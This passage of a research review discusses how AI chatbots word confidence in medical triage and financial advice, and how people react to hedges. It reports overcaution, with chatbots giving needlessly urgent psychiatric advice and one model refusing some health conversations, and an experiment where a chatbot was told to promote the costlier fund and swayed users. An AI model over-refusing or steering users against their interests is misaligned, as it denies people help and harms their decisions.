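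The reanalysis also weakens the 52% figure by questioning the right answer to the asthma case. The physician who reviewed the models' answers thought that advice other than immediate emergency care could also be defensible for that patient. Three physicians on the original study had thought only emergency care was defensible, and guidelines supported them, so one more opinion can't settle the question. Without the asthma answers, the original study has only the five ketoacidosis misses.

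Those five are harder to dismiss, though the newer models did better. When the ketoacidosis case included laboratory results, all six recommended emergency care every time, in every format. But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 original variants of the case without laboratory results, it recommended emergency care in only nine, and including a friend's comment made its answers less consistent. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show whether OpenAI has corrected the problem.

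The choice of emergencies matters as much as the format, because a model can do very well on a broad set of emergencies and still repeatedly mishandle one illness. OpenAI reports error rates of 1.4% for the small reasoning version of GPT-5 and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o on urgent conversations in HealthBench, its health benchmark.

### When the advice is too urgent

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, March 2026) found the opposite tendency in mental health. The researchers gave 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 112 cases with four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 were recommendations that were too urgent. In the other 23, they missed an emergency and recommended assessment within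 24 to 48 hours, which happened in 5.5% of 415 emergencies. When the right advice was assessment within a week, they gave it only about 20% of the time.

Whether this caution is sensible depends on how bad each mistake is. There were about 33 needlessly urgent recommendations for each missed emergency, so the missed emergencies did more harm only if each was, on average, more than about 33 times as bad. That is plausible for a suicidal patient advised to book an early appointment instead of seeking emergency care. But a quarter of the test cases were emergencies, a far higher share than among people who ask a chatbot about low mood or poor sleep. In ordinary use, needlessly urgent recommendations would therefore outnumber missed emergencies by even more.

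Clinicians often disagreed about how urgent a case was. When 50 of them rated the cases, two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63% of the time. The chatbots missed 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians rated as emergencies. The researchers used a language model to write messages that included every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words. Few people in distress would write such thorough messages, and the chatbots may do worse with less information.

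In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often recognised severe deterioration but justified a delay because the patient had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 of these cases and in 96% of all their answers, so the ratings gave users almost no help in spotting mistakes.

### Probabilities without words

Stated confidence was also nearly always high in the licensing-exam tests by Bentegeac and colleagues. But exam questions require a fact or a diagnosis, while a patient needs to know what to do.

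*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked models for probabilities of actions. In September 2026, the study tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options, and four general-purpose models. The four options were to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. The test had 135 decisions from 62 cases, in which the information arrived in stages.

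| Model | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score | Recognised that it needed more information (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 13 points | 0.630 | 3 |
| GPT Luna | 20 points | 0.667 | 4 |
| Jev | 23 points | 0.610 | 3 |
| GPT Sol | 24 points | 0.632 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 points | 0.793 | 0 |
| Same probabilities for every patient | 1 point | 0.730 | 0 |

The Brier score here sums the squared errors across all four options, so giving each option a 25% probability would score 0.75. The last row is a baseline that ignored the patient and used only how often each action had been right in other cases. It had by far the best calibration error but would be useless for triage. Four of the five models had better Brier scores than the baseline because their probabilities varied with the patient, although those probabilities were often wrong.

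The models' main weakness was recommending care too soon. The best model, GPT Sol, asked for more information in 10 of the 37 decisions where that was the right action. When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it identified 36 of the 37 cases where it didn't, but it also asked for more in 54 of the 98 cases where it did. A stricter cut-off, chosen on other cases, reduced the 36 to 26 and the 54 to 15. An extra question does little harm to a patient with a rash but could delay care for a patient with chest pain, so the best cut-off depends on the symptoms.

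You et al. turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, and the models might do better with it on. They also asked for probabilities without any explanation, so their study didn't test how the models would word their advice. A model that gives urgent care a 60% probability might write "go now" or "you may want to get checked". None of these confidence studies compared a model's numbers with the advice it would write to the same patient, and the patient would normally see only the advice.

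### What HealthBench rewards

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, grades written answers. It contains 5,000 conversations and draws on the work of 262 physicians, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test. Of these conversations, 1,071 test "responding under uncertainty", which *Medmarks* (2026) describes as recognising when information is incomplete or medical knowledge is uncertain, and hedging appropriately.

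Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is:

score = points earned / total positive points available

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report a test of their own company's medical assistant. In one example, a clinician asked about a patient with haemophilia who was still bleeding and whose blood pressure was falling. The assistant earned 7 points for recommending fluids but lost 10 for failing to tell the clinician to call for emergency help. It earned nothing on two other criteria, worth 10 and 8 points, so it scored −3 out of 25. In this case, the benchmark rightly penalised advice that lacked a firm instruction.

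Another user demanded a definitive cause for a headache and refused to give more information. The criteria allotted 5 points for suitable hedging and 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice. The assistant said it couldn't make a diagnosis from so little information, listed possible causes and advised the user to see a professional, which earned all 10 points. That answer was reasonable, but a model could probably earn the same score by giving a stock reply to every question about headaches.

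*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would use a finer, five-point scale to grade how answers express uncertainty. A generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" gets 2, and an answer that names the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray, gets 3. To get 5, an answer must separate what is established, probable, possible and unresolved. Where relevant, it must also suggest a proportionate next step or explain why the doubt can't yet be resolved.

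OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as a tool for "support, not diagnosis", according to Medical Economics. This disclaimer applies equally to advice about a cold and advice about a stroke, so it doesn't help a patient decide which recommendation to doubt. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health argue that people still use tools with disclaimers for triage. Counting disclaimers is therefore a poor way to measure whether a model's advice is suitably cautious.

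Published scores on the uncertainty theme vary widely. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. On 821 questions from this theme, the summaries earned 47% of the available points for accuracy and completeness. Of the 625 summaries that could be penalized for inaccuracy, 27.5% were. The summaries did better on emergency referrals, with 62% of the points and penalties in 13% of summaries. *MedPsy* (2026) introduces small medical models that can run on a phone or laptop. It reports that a model with 4 billion parameters scored 76% on the uncertainty theme and 61% on that theme's hardest conversations.

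The two studies used different graders and counted different criteria, so these figures don't show that the small model handles uncertainty better than Google's summaries. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much graders can differ. Three language models graded the same answers to 610 mental-health conversations, and the most lenient grader's scores averaged about 12 percentage points above the strictest one's, although all three ranked the 20 tested models in nearly the same order. After correcting for strictness, Flathers and colleagues found no clear sign that any grader preferred models from its own company. Such a preference could matter because OpenAI created both the benchmark and its usual grader, GPT-4.1.

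The results also suggest that newer models aren't necessarily better at such conversations. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, were statistically tied at the top with overall scores of 61% to 63%. In three model families, the newest release scored slightly below its predecessor. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer in 10 of the 610 conversations and scored near or below zero on them, so abstaining isn't a safe choice on this benchmark.

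A model can hedge well and still score low on the uncertainty theme, because the criteria for these conversations also cover facts, completeness and clarity. Inspect Evals reports that completeness accounts for 39% of all HealthBench criteria, and that physicians writing without AI scored 13% overall. The physicians probably scored low because they wrote shorter answers that left out many of the listed points, not because they were bad at medicine.

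A study by You and colleagues used part of HealthBench for a narrower test that comes closer to measuring the strength of advice. It used 453 conversations that physicians had classed as emergencies, non-emergencies or conditional cases, where the need for emergency care depended on further facts. The five models recognised between 62% and 86% of the conditional cases, and none wrongly chose immediate emergency care for more than 6 of the 134 non-emergencies. But the models only had to choose a category, and a model that picks "conditional" might still leave the condition out of its written advice.

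### Too strong, too weak or simply wrong?

Advice can be firmly worded and still not urgent enough. "You must see a doctor within 48 hours" is firm, but it is dangerous for someone with ketoacidosis because it recommends the wrong action. Softening it to "you could consider seeing a doctor this week" would make it worse. When ChatGPT Health missed emergencies, the problem was therefore mainly wrong advice, which a developer can't correct by adding hedges.

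GPT-5.2's answers about weak recommendations in bowel guidelines are the clearest examples of wording that is too strong. Their content was nearly always right, so replacing "should" with "could consider" and giving the reason would correct most of them. Jev made a related error by recommending care before asking for essential information in 34 of the 37 cases where it should have asked, though a conditional recommendation might have been acceptable in some of them. The psychiatric advice was too urgent, but those results don't show whether it was also too firmly worded.

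More cautious wording doesn't correct an inaccurate claim. If one of Google's summaries gives the wrong dose of a drug, adding "possibly" may stop some readers from relying on it, but it doesn't give them the right dose. The same applies to the five of GPT-5.2's 59 original answers that didn't match the content of the guideline.

There is much less evidence about wording that is too weak. Six of GPT-5.2's answers to strong recommendations failed on wording, but the marks don't show how many were too hesitant. Some triage tests accept only a letter as the answer, so there is no wording to assess. Others convert free text into a level of urgency, so "go to hospital now" and "you might want to go to hospital now" get the same score. A chatbot could pass either kind of test while leaving a patient with a heart attack unsure whether to go to hospital.

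## What have tests of financial advice found?

Maida and colleagues could compare GPT-5.2's wording with the grades that guideline panels had given to the same advice. Financial advice seldom has such grades. Its results are a poor substitute, because they can take decades to arrive and a good recommendation can lose money. The right action also depends on the client's means and aims. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, point out that reasonable advisers disagree about the best portfolio for the same person, partly because they expect different returns. Net benefit is also hard to calculate, because finance has no equivalent of the later diagnosis that can show which patients needed treatment.

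### What one year's return can show

Suppose shares beat cash by 5 percentage points a year on average, and the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 18 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, shares will beat cash in about 61% of years, so sound advice to hold shares for the long term would look wrong after one year about 39% of the time. A tester would need about 52 years of data to be reasonably sure from returns alone that shares had any advantage ((2 × 18/5)² ≈ 52).

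Adding more clients to a test of financial advice hardly helps, because clients who buy the same share fund all gain or lose together. A thousand of them give the tester one piece of evidence, while 1,000 people asking about chest pain give nearly 1,000, since whether one person has a heart attack is almost unrelated to whether the next one does.

A live test by two economists at Spain's securities regulator shows how noisy short-term results are. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked four chatbots each month from April 2025 to January 2026 which of the 35 companies in Spain's main share index would beat the index. With a detailed prompt, ChatGPT was correct for 34% of the companies in its worst month and 71% in its best. The version of ChatGPT changed during the test, but chance alone could explain much of the range, because random guesses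 about 35 unrelated companies would usually score between 33% and 67%.

The economists also judged the reasoning separately from the returns, and found that fluent text often hid mistakes. One answer turned a description of a company as "overvalued" into an exact price-to-earnings ratio, which made vague evidence look precise. Another cut a score from 0.58 to 0.55 to reflect "uncertainty", which made the uncertainty look measured even though the model had no method for choosing the size of the cut.

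Another solution is to score a decision by what an investor could reasonably expect at the time. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors who had access to an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. She calculated each investor's "return loss", the expected return given up by holding too narrow a mix of investments for the risk taken. Adopting the assistant reduced this loss by 0.43 percentage points on average. The measure doesn't penalise investors for a bad year in the market, but it covers only diversification, so it can't show whether someone should have kept the money in cash for next month's rent.

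### Does a model's confidence predict share prices?

Predictions about single companies are easier to check than advice, because thousands of them come true or fail every day. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) used such predictions to test whether GPT-4o's internal confidence was informative. They gave the model a news article about a company and asked it to write A if the news was good for the share price and B if it was bad. Before the model wrote either letter, they read the probability it assigned to each and scaled the two to add up to 1. They limited the answer to one letter so that the probability wouldn't be split among synonyms.

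The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the two probabilities, using the same formula as for groups of repeated answers. They also defined a simpler measure, inner confidence, as the distance of p, the probability of A, from 0.5:

inner confidence = |p − 0.5|

A 90% probability of A gives an inner confidence of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.33. A 10% probability gives the same values, because it means a 90% probability that the news is bad. Ranking predictions from highest to lowest inner confidence gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest entropy.

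The first test used 100,000 articles published after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised what happened next. About 51% of predictions were right in the fifth with the lowest inner confidence, little better than a coin toss, compared with 64.7% in the fifth with the highest. These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers compared each prediction with the whole day's price change. The articles appeared between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., so some may have mentioned a change that had already happened.

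The second test avoided this problem by using overnight news to trade the next day. The researchers simulated buying shares with good news and betting against shares with bad news, then compared the results of using all the news with the results of using only some of it. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe investment's return, divided by how much the return varies, so a higher ratio means more return for the risk.

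| News used | Average yearly return above a safe investment | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −9.8% | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |
| Low stated confidence | −3.6% | −0.11 |

Ignoring the roughly 18% of news articles for which GPT-4o had low inner confidence improved the results, but selecting articles by the confidence it stated in its answer did not. When the researchers ran the same article several times, stated confidence averaged about 0.03 higher after the model wrote A than after it wrote B.

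Ordinary investors should not expect such returns, because the simulation traded every day, which would be expensive, and did best with small companies whose shares are harder to trade. But comparing the rows shows that inner confidence could identify predictions that weren't worth acting on.

Chen and colleagues used inner confidence only to rank predictions, and their results show why it would be a poor guide to wording. In versions of the first test that added a remark about analysts' opinions, inner confidence averaged about 0.48, meaning GPT-4o gave its chosen letter a probability of about 98%. But even the most confident fifth of its original predictions were wrong more than a third of the time. Software that turned "98%" into "you should buy" would give firm advice far too often unless it first recalibrated the probabilities against real outcomes.

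### Confidence that follows a company's size

A model's confidence can also reflect how well known a company is. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 150 American companies in *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*. They repeatedly showed each model two companies, asked which was the better investment, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of its answer.

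Confidence tended to be higher for companies with a higher market value and for those that generated more cash. Profitability and growth had weaker or less consistent relationships with confidence. A company's broad sector, such as energy or technology, accounted for 16% to 31% of the variation in confidence, depending on the model. Its narrower industry accounted for 52% to 67%, though dividing 150 companies into many small groups would explain some of the variation by chance.

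The researchers suggest that large, familiar companies appear more often in the models' training data. If a chatbot based its wording on the models' confidence, it might write "you should buy" about a famous company and "you could consider" about an obscure one, even if the evidence for both was equally good. The researchers didn't test whether the confident choices earned more, and large companies may deserve more confidence in some respects. For example, their shares are often less volatile. The researchers found that confidence varies with company size and industry, but they didn't establish how much of that variation is a mistake.

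A model's recommendation can also change when its stated probabilities barely change. Zheng, in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found that showing a model positive images unrelated to the payoffs raised its share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. Its probability estimates hardly moved and stayed close to the correct values.

### A lifetime of following the advice

Since nobody can wait 40 years to see how a chatbot's clients fare, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated their lives. They first asked about 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. The researchers then created 1,000 imaginary people aged 22 with no savings, and repeated these steps for every year of their lives:

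1. Choose a request written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replace its figures with those of the imaginary person.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for advice in 200 words or fewer.
3. Use a smaller model to convert the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. Draw that year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, and update the person's finances.

Simulating many lives averages out good and bad luck. The researchers could also compare the advice with the choices that a standard economic model of lifetime saving produces given the same luck.

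In March 2026 they reported that the advice was better than what most of the people surveyed were doing. About a third of those people held no shares, but over 99% of the imaginary people came to own some, mostly through diversified funds. The typical share of wealth in the stock market was about 65%, and it declined after age 45. On average, people who followed the advice had more than $1 million at retirement. Results for Gemini 3 Flash were similar.

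The details of the advice were worse in three ways. GPT-5.2 favoured round numbers, and about 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. When people lost their jobs, following its advice cut their spending by about half, even if they had savings to draw on. Its advice on saving would suit only someone who valued spending next year about 4% more than spending now, whereas economists usually assume that people prefer to spend sooner. A more detailed prompt written by the researchers reduced all three problems.

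GPT-5.2 also recommended fewer shares in response to requests written by women, which was the main reason its advice to them led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than its advice to men. The researchers added "I am a man" or a similar label to requests at random, and estimated that two-thirds of the difference in recommended shares came from what people wrote and one-third from the model's response to the stated gender.

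The simulation assumes that people follow every recommendation exactly, however weakly GPT-5.2 words it. In one published example, the model told a 22-year-old earning $29,480 to save or invest 15% to 30% of income, but added that "even $50–$200/mo is fine". The simulation recorded this advice as $6,633 a year, using the midpoint of the percentages, 22.5%. A reader might reasonably have chosen one of the smaller amounts, which come to between $600 and $2,400 a year.

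### Cautious advice and uncertain wording

*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, July 2026) reported a comparison between 190 professional advisers and nine language models. All read about the same ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one of seven portfolios, ranging from low to high risk, for each client. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. With the most cautious model setup, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 after 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation.

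Fees would remove nearly all of that difference. An adviser's typical fee of 1% a year would reduce the figure for human advice to about £190,300, and above 1.03% the client would do better with the most cautious AI advice. The study assumed the AI advice was free.

These figures are estimates based on assumed returns, and the average adviser isn't a standard of good advice, so they don't show that the models were wrong to be cautious. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the study, which tested only two models, found that advisers who took more risk with their own money were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. Those advisers answered in 2019 and early 2020, years before the models did. The stronger criticism of the models is that their extra caution reduced expected returns without making long-term returns much steadier. That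 criticism doesn't apply to every model, since some newer ones recommended more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers overall.

Choosing a safe investment is also different from sounding unsure, and either can change without the other:

| | Firm wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk action | "You should keep all your savings in cash." | "You could consider keeping your savings in cash." |
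| High-risk action | "You should put all your savings into shares." | "You could consider putting your savings into shares." |

Advice can be both cautious and overconfident. For example, a 25-year-old saving for retirement might lose a great deal by following the advice "You should keep all your savings in cash". The models in the King's comparison chose a numbered portfolio, so their choices show how cautious they were but not how sure they would have sounded.

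### How much of the client's situation counts?

Firm financial advice is justified only if the adviser has considered the facts that could reverse it. In April 2026, Ross and Lo tested whether AI models do this. They gave GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 the details of 1,000 invented clients, and each model divided each client's money among 20 products, such as savings accounts, bonds and share funds. The researchers then trained simpler statistical models to predict those allocations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

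The client's stated risk tolerance had 88% of the weight in predicting GPT-4o's allocations to shares. Age, income, savings, debts and all other details had the remaining 12%. The researchers measured this concentration by squaring each detail's fraction of the weight and adding the results. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, where a score of 1 would mean only one detail mattered.

The largest GPT-5.4 model used the details more evenly. Risk tolerance had 55% of the weight for shares. The most important detail for cash was how much money the client could readily access, which had 30%. Requiring the models to search the web reduced GPT-4o's reliance on risk tolerance much more for cash than for shares. The search requirement also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios vary less between clients.

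Risk tolerance covers only a client's willingness to take risks. Their capacity to bear losses depends on their income, savings and debts, and on when they need the money. A 30-year-old with a secure job and a 70-year-old who needs the money within five years may both call themselves "aggressive" investors, but a crash would harm the older one much more. People also say they are willing to take more risk after prices have risen.

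Nobody knows exactly how much weight risk tolerance should have, and some of the 1,000 clients had unlikely combinations of age, income and wealth because the researchers varied these independently. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, which tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found that they could generally give suitable advice. But the profiles differed in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience. A model could respond well to all of these and still neglect a client's debts or when the client needs the money.

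### What a test of wording would need

None of these studies graded how firmly the models worded their recommendations. Most asked for a letter, a portfolio or a set of percentages. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, a preprint from May 2026, tested newer models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they also had to choose between conservative, balanced and aggressive portfolios. The wording could matter a great deal, since chatbots can sway investors. In an experiment described by Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the share of people choosing the better of two funds fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

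A direct test would need some cases where firm advice is right and others where it isn't. A clear case for firm advice would be an employee who can pay $1,000 into a pension and have her employer add another $1,000. She has ample savings, no expensive debts and no need for the money before she retires. Ignoring tax, the pension's investments would have to lose more than half their value to leave her worse off than if she had kept her $1,000 in cash. She would be better off paying in under nearly every plausible forecast, so the model should write "you should" and not "you could consider".

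In a close case, a homeowner with a $200,000 mortgage might choose between fixing the interest rate at 5% for five years and paying a variable rate that is now 4.5%. Compared with the fixed rate, the variable rate would save about $2,000 a year if it averaged 4% and cost about $2,000 a year more if it averaged 6%. If both averages are plausible and the homeowner could afford either, a firm recommendation would be overconfident. A good answer would explain that the choice depends on future rates and on how much the homeowner values a predictable payment.

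The tester could then change one fact, so that the homeowner couldn't afford the payments at 6%. The forecast would be the same, but the possible harm would be much greater because they might lose the home. The advice to fix the rate should therefore become firm. If the wording stayed the same, the advice would not reflect the homeowner's capacity for risk.

Financial experts should agree on the best action for each case, and how strongly to recommend it, before they see any answers. They should also check whether reasonable changes in their assumptions would reverse their ranking of the actions. The models should answer each case several times in ordinary prose. Coders who don't know the experts' decisions should then grade how strongly each answer is worded, with a separate mark for whether the recommended action is right.

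The clear cases should include some where the right action is to take a risk and some where it is to avoid one, such as keeping a house deposit out of shares when the purchase is three months away. Otherwise, a model that firmly recommended the safest option every time could score well. The close cases would reveal whether a model uses firm wording even when the choice is not clear. If it wrote "you should" in 18 of 20 clear cases and 16 of 20 close ones, clients would learn almost nothing from its wording about which recommendations to question.

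## How do people respond to firm and hedged advice?

Wording that matches the uncertainty behind advice is useful only if it helps readers make better decisions. Readers can follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or ignore right advice (under-reliance). A hedge that reduces one mistake may increase the other, so an experiment has to measure both.

### What "rare" and "common" mean to patients

People attach very different probabilities to the same word. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review of research published up to September 2020, covers 33 studies of the general public and 145 expressions. The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. Individual readers' interpretations vary more than these averages.

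On European drug labels, these words officially refer to much lower frequencies. A "common" side effect occurs in 1% to 10% of users, and a "rare" one in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Someone who takes "rare" to mean 7% overestimates the risk by a factor of at least 70 and might refuse a drug worth taking. A chatbot that copied the word correctly from the label would still mislead that person.

The survey by Griebenow and colleagues showed that doctors also interpret uncertain language differently. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research showing that even doctors often misunderstand statistical uncertainty. They also describe a case where the public confused the certainty of a finding with the size of a risk. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in Group 1, its category for substances that cause cancer. The category doesn't indicate how much a substance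 raises the risk, but the announcement caused widespread alarm.

Numbers avoid some of this confusion. In 10 of the 12 samples that the systematic review examined for preferences, most people wanted numbers, either alone or with words. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) argues that putting numbers beside the words should make interpretations more consistent. One example is "very unlikely (05–20%)", which uses the range US intelligence guidelines give for the phrase.

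### From "I'm not sure" to "I know"

Even if readers disagree about what a phrase means, it can strongly affect what they do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on simulated AI answers to trivia questions when the answers began with different phrases:

| Start of the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
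| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, because each phrase probably had only about 25 responses (every percentage is a multiple of 4). But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

The figure for "I'm not sure" shows that a hedge can be too strong. If a model used that phrase whenever its answers had a 60% chance of being right, nearly everyone would reject answers that were right more often than not. This does little harm if people can look up the answer, but it could do a lot of harm if the advice was to call an ambulance.

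### Hedges on medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedged AI answers to medical questions on 404 online workers in the United States. In September 2023, each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any source of information. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

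One of these three groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the last group, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was correct.

People who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 75% and raised accuracy to 73%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 78% and accuracy 68%, but these differences from the group without hedges could be due to chance. The group without AI did best, with 74% right, and spent less time on each question. That result would probably not hold for an AI system that was right much more than half the time.

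Because the questions had only two possible answers, the published accuracy figures also reveal both kinds of mistake:

| Answers people saw | Followed a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52% | 17% |

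Adding an impersonal hedge reduced over-reliance by about 15 percentage points when the answer was wrong, but increased under-reliance by about 12 points when it was right. The hedge would therefore improve users' accuracy only if the answer had less than about a 57% chance of being right (15.2/(15.2 + 11.7)). For first-person hedges, the cut-off is about 74% by the same calculation. An AI system that was right 90% of the time would therefore make its users less accurate if it hedged at random.

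These cut-offs are rough because Kim and colleagues' analysis of the two kinds of mistake was exploratory and had wide margins of error. The cut-offs also treat both mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly following an answer were much worse than wrongly rejecting it, hedging would be worthwhile even for answers more likely to be right.

The table also shows a possible reason that first-person hedges worked better overall. People who saw them were more careful even with unhedged answers, following 56% of the wrong ones compared with 67% in the group without hedges. They also reported less desire to use the system, averaging 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3. The hedges may have reduced trust in the whole system as well as in the hedged answers. That helped when half of the answers were wrong, but it could be harmful with a more accurate system.

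Hedges also led people to check answers more often. In the first-person group, people did their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But one participant thought the hedges were there "to absolve it of responsibility" if the system was wrong. Readers who see a hedge only as legal protection, and not as information about the answer, have little reason to act on it.

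### Doubting an answer without having a better one

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people can tell from a model's explanation how confident the model is. The 301 US participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, which are now old models. For each of 40 answers, participants estimated the chance that it was right. Those who saw multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as physics and history, also chose an answer themselves.

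The models' word probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6, slightly better than guessing, and they overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Some of that overestimation came from the test's design, because the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and only about half of the multiple-choice answers were right. People used to more accurate chatbots had reason to expect better.

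The researchers then varied the explanations. People's confidence fell when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and rose when it began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence, although the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that hedges once and then writes three detailed paragraphs may therefore weaken the hedge's effect.

To estimate the effect of suitable hedges, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated and more reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

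This is probably because they didn't know enough to improve on the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Together with the models' overall accuracy, these figures imply that people accepted about 78% of wrong answers and 86% of right ones. The study doesn't report how hedges changed those two rates.

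Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search the internet, which may explain why hedges improved their accuracy. Readers can learn from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, but they also need a way to find a better one. A patient, for example, might get a test or call a pharmacist. "I'm not sure this is an allergy, so ask a pharmacist before taking another tablet" is therefore more useful than "I'm not sure this is an allergy."

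### Following a chatbot's advice about funds

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the fund experiment that Evidence Investor described. Participants chose between two imaginary funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees, so the one with lower fees was better whatever the market did.

Each participant first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units for each purchase and 3% of the final value. For each period's investment, the part left after fees, before any market gains or losses, is:

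(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

Someone who invested 45 units would have 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 in fund A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 in fund B, so A was better. Someone who invested 100 units would have 89.2 in A and 91.2 in B, so B was better. Fund B was the better choice for investments above about 67 units.

The experiment ran in April and May 2026. About 300 people chose without advice, and about 300 chose in each combination of adviser and promoted fund. The chatbot used GPT-5 mini and was told to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random.

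| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Person without professional training, paid to promote a fund | 80% | 49% |

People followed 87% of the chatbot's good recommendations and 66% of its bad ones, so over-reliance was a much bigger problem than under-reliance. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The chatbot therefore raised that share by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and cut it by almost 30 when it promoted the other. Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no clear difference, although they didn't know which fund would earn the bank a bonus.

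When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 cases, so the bad advice didn't come from a lack of knowledge. The chatbot and the human advisers made clear recommendations at similar rates, so there is little sign that the chatbot was more persuasive because it was more direct.

The experiment didn't vary how much uncertainty the chatbot expressed, so it didn't test whether hedging would have protected anyone. Firm advice was also appropriate, because simple arithmetic identified the better fund. Hedging good advice might have led more people to ignore it. The problem was that the chatbot recommended the wrong fund. A company that instructs a chatbot to do that has no reason to make it sound unsure.

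### Learning to correct for overconfidence

People may learn how much to trust a system by using it repeatedly. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI prediction of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the prediction was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help them judge.

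The AI was right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its confidence score differed:

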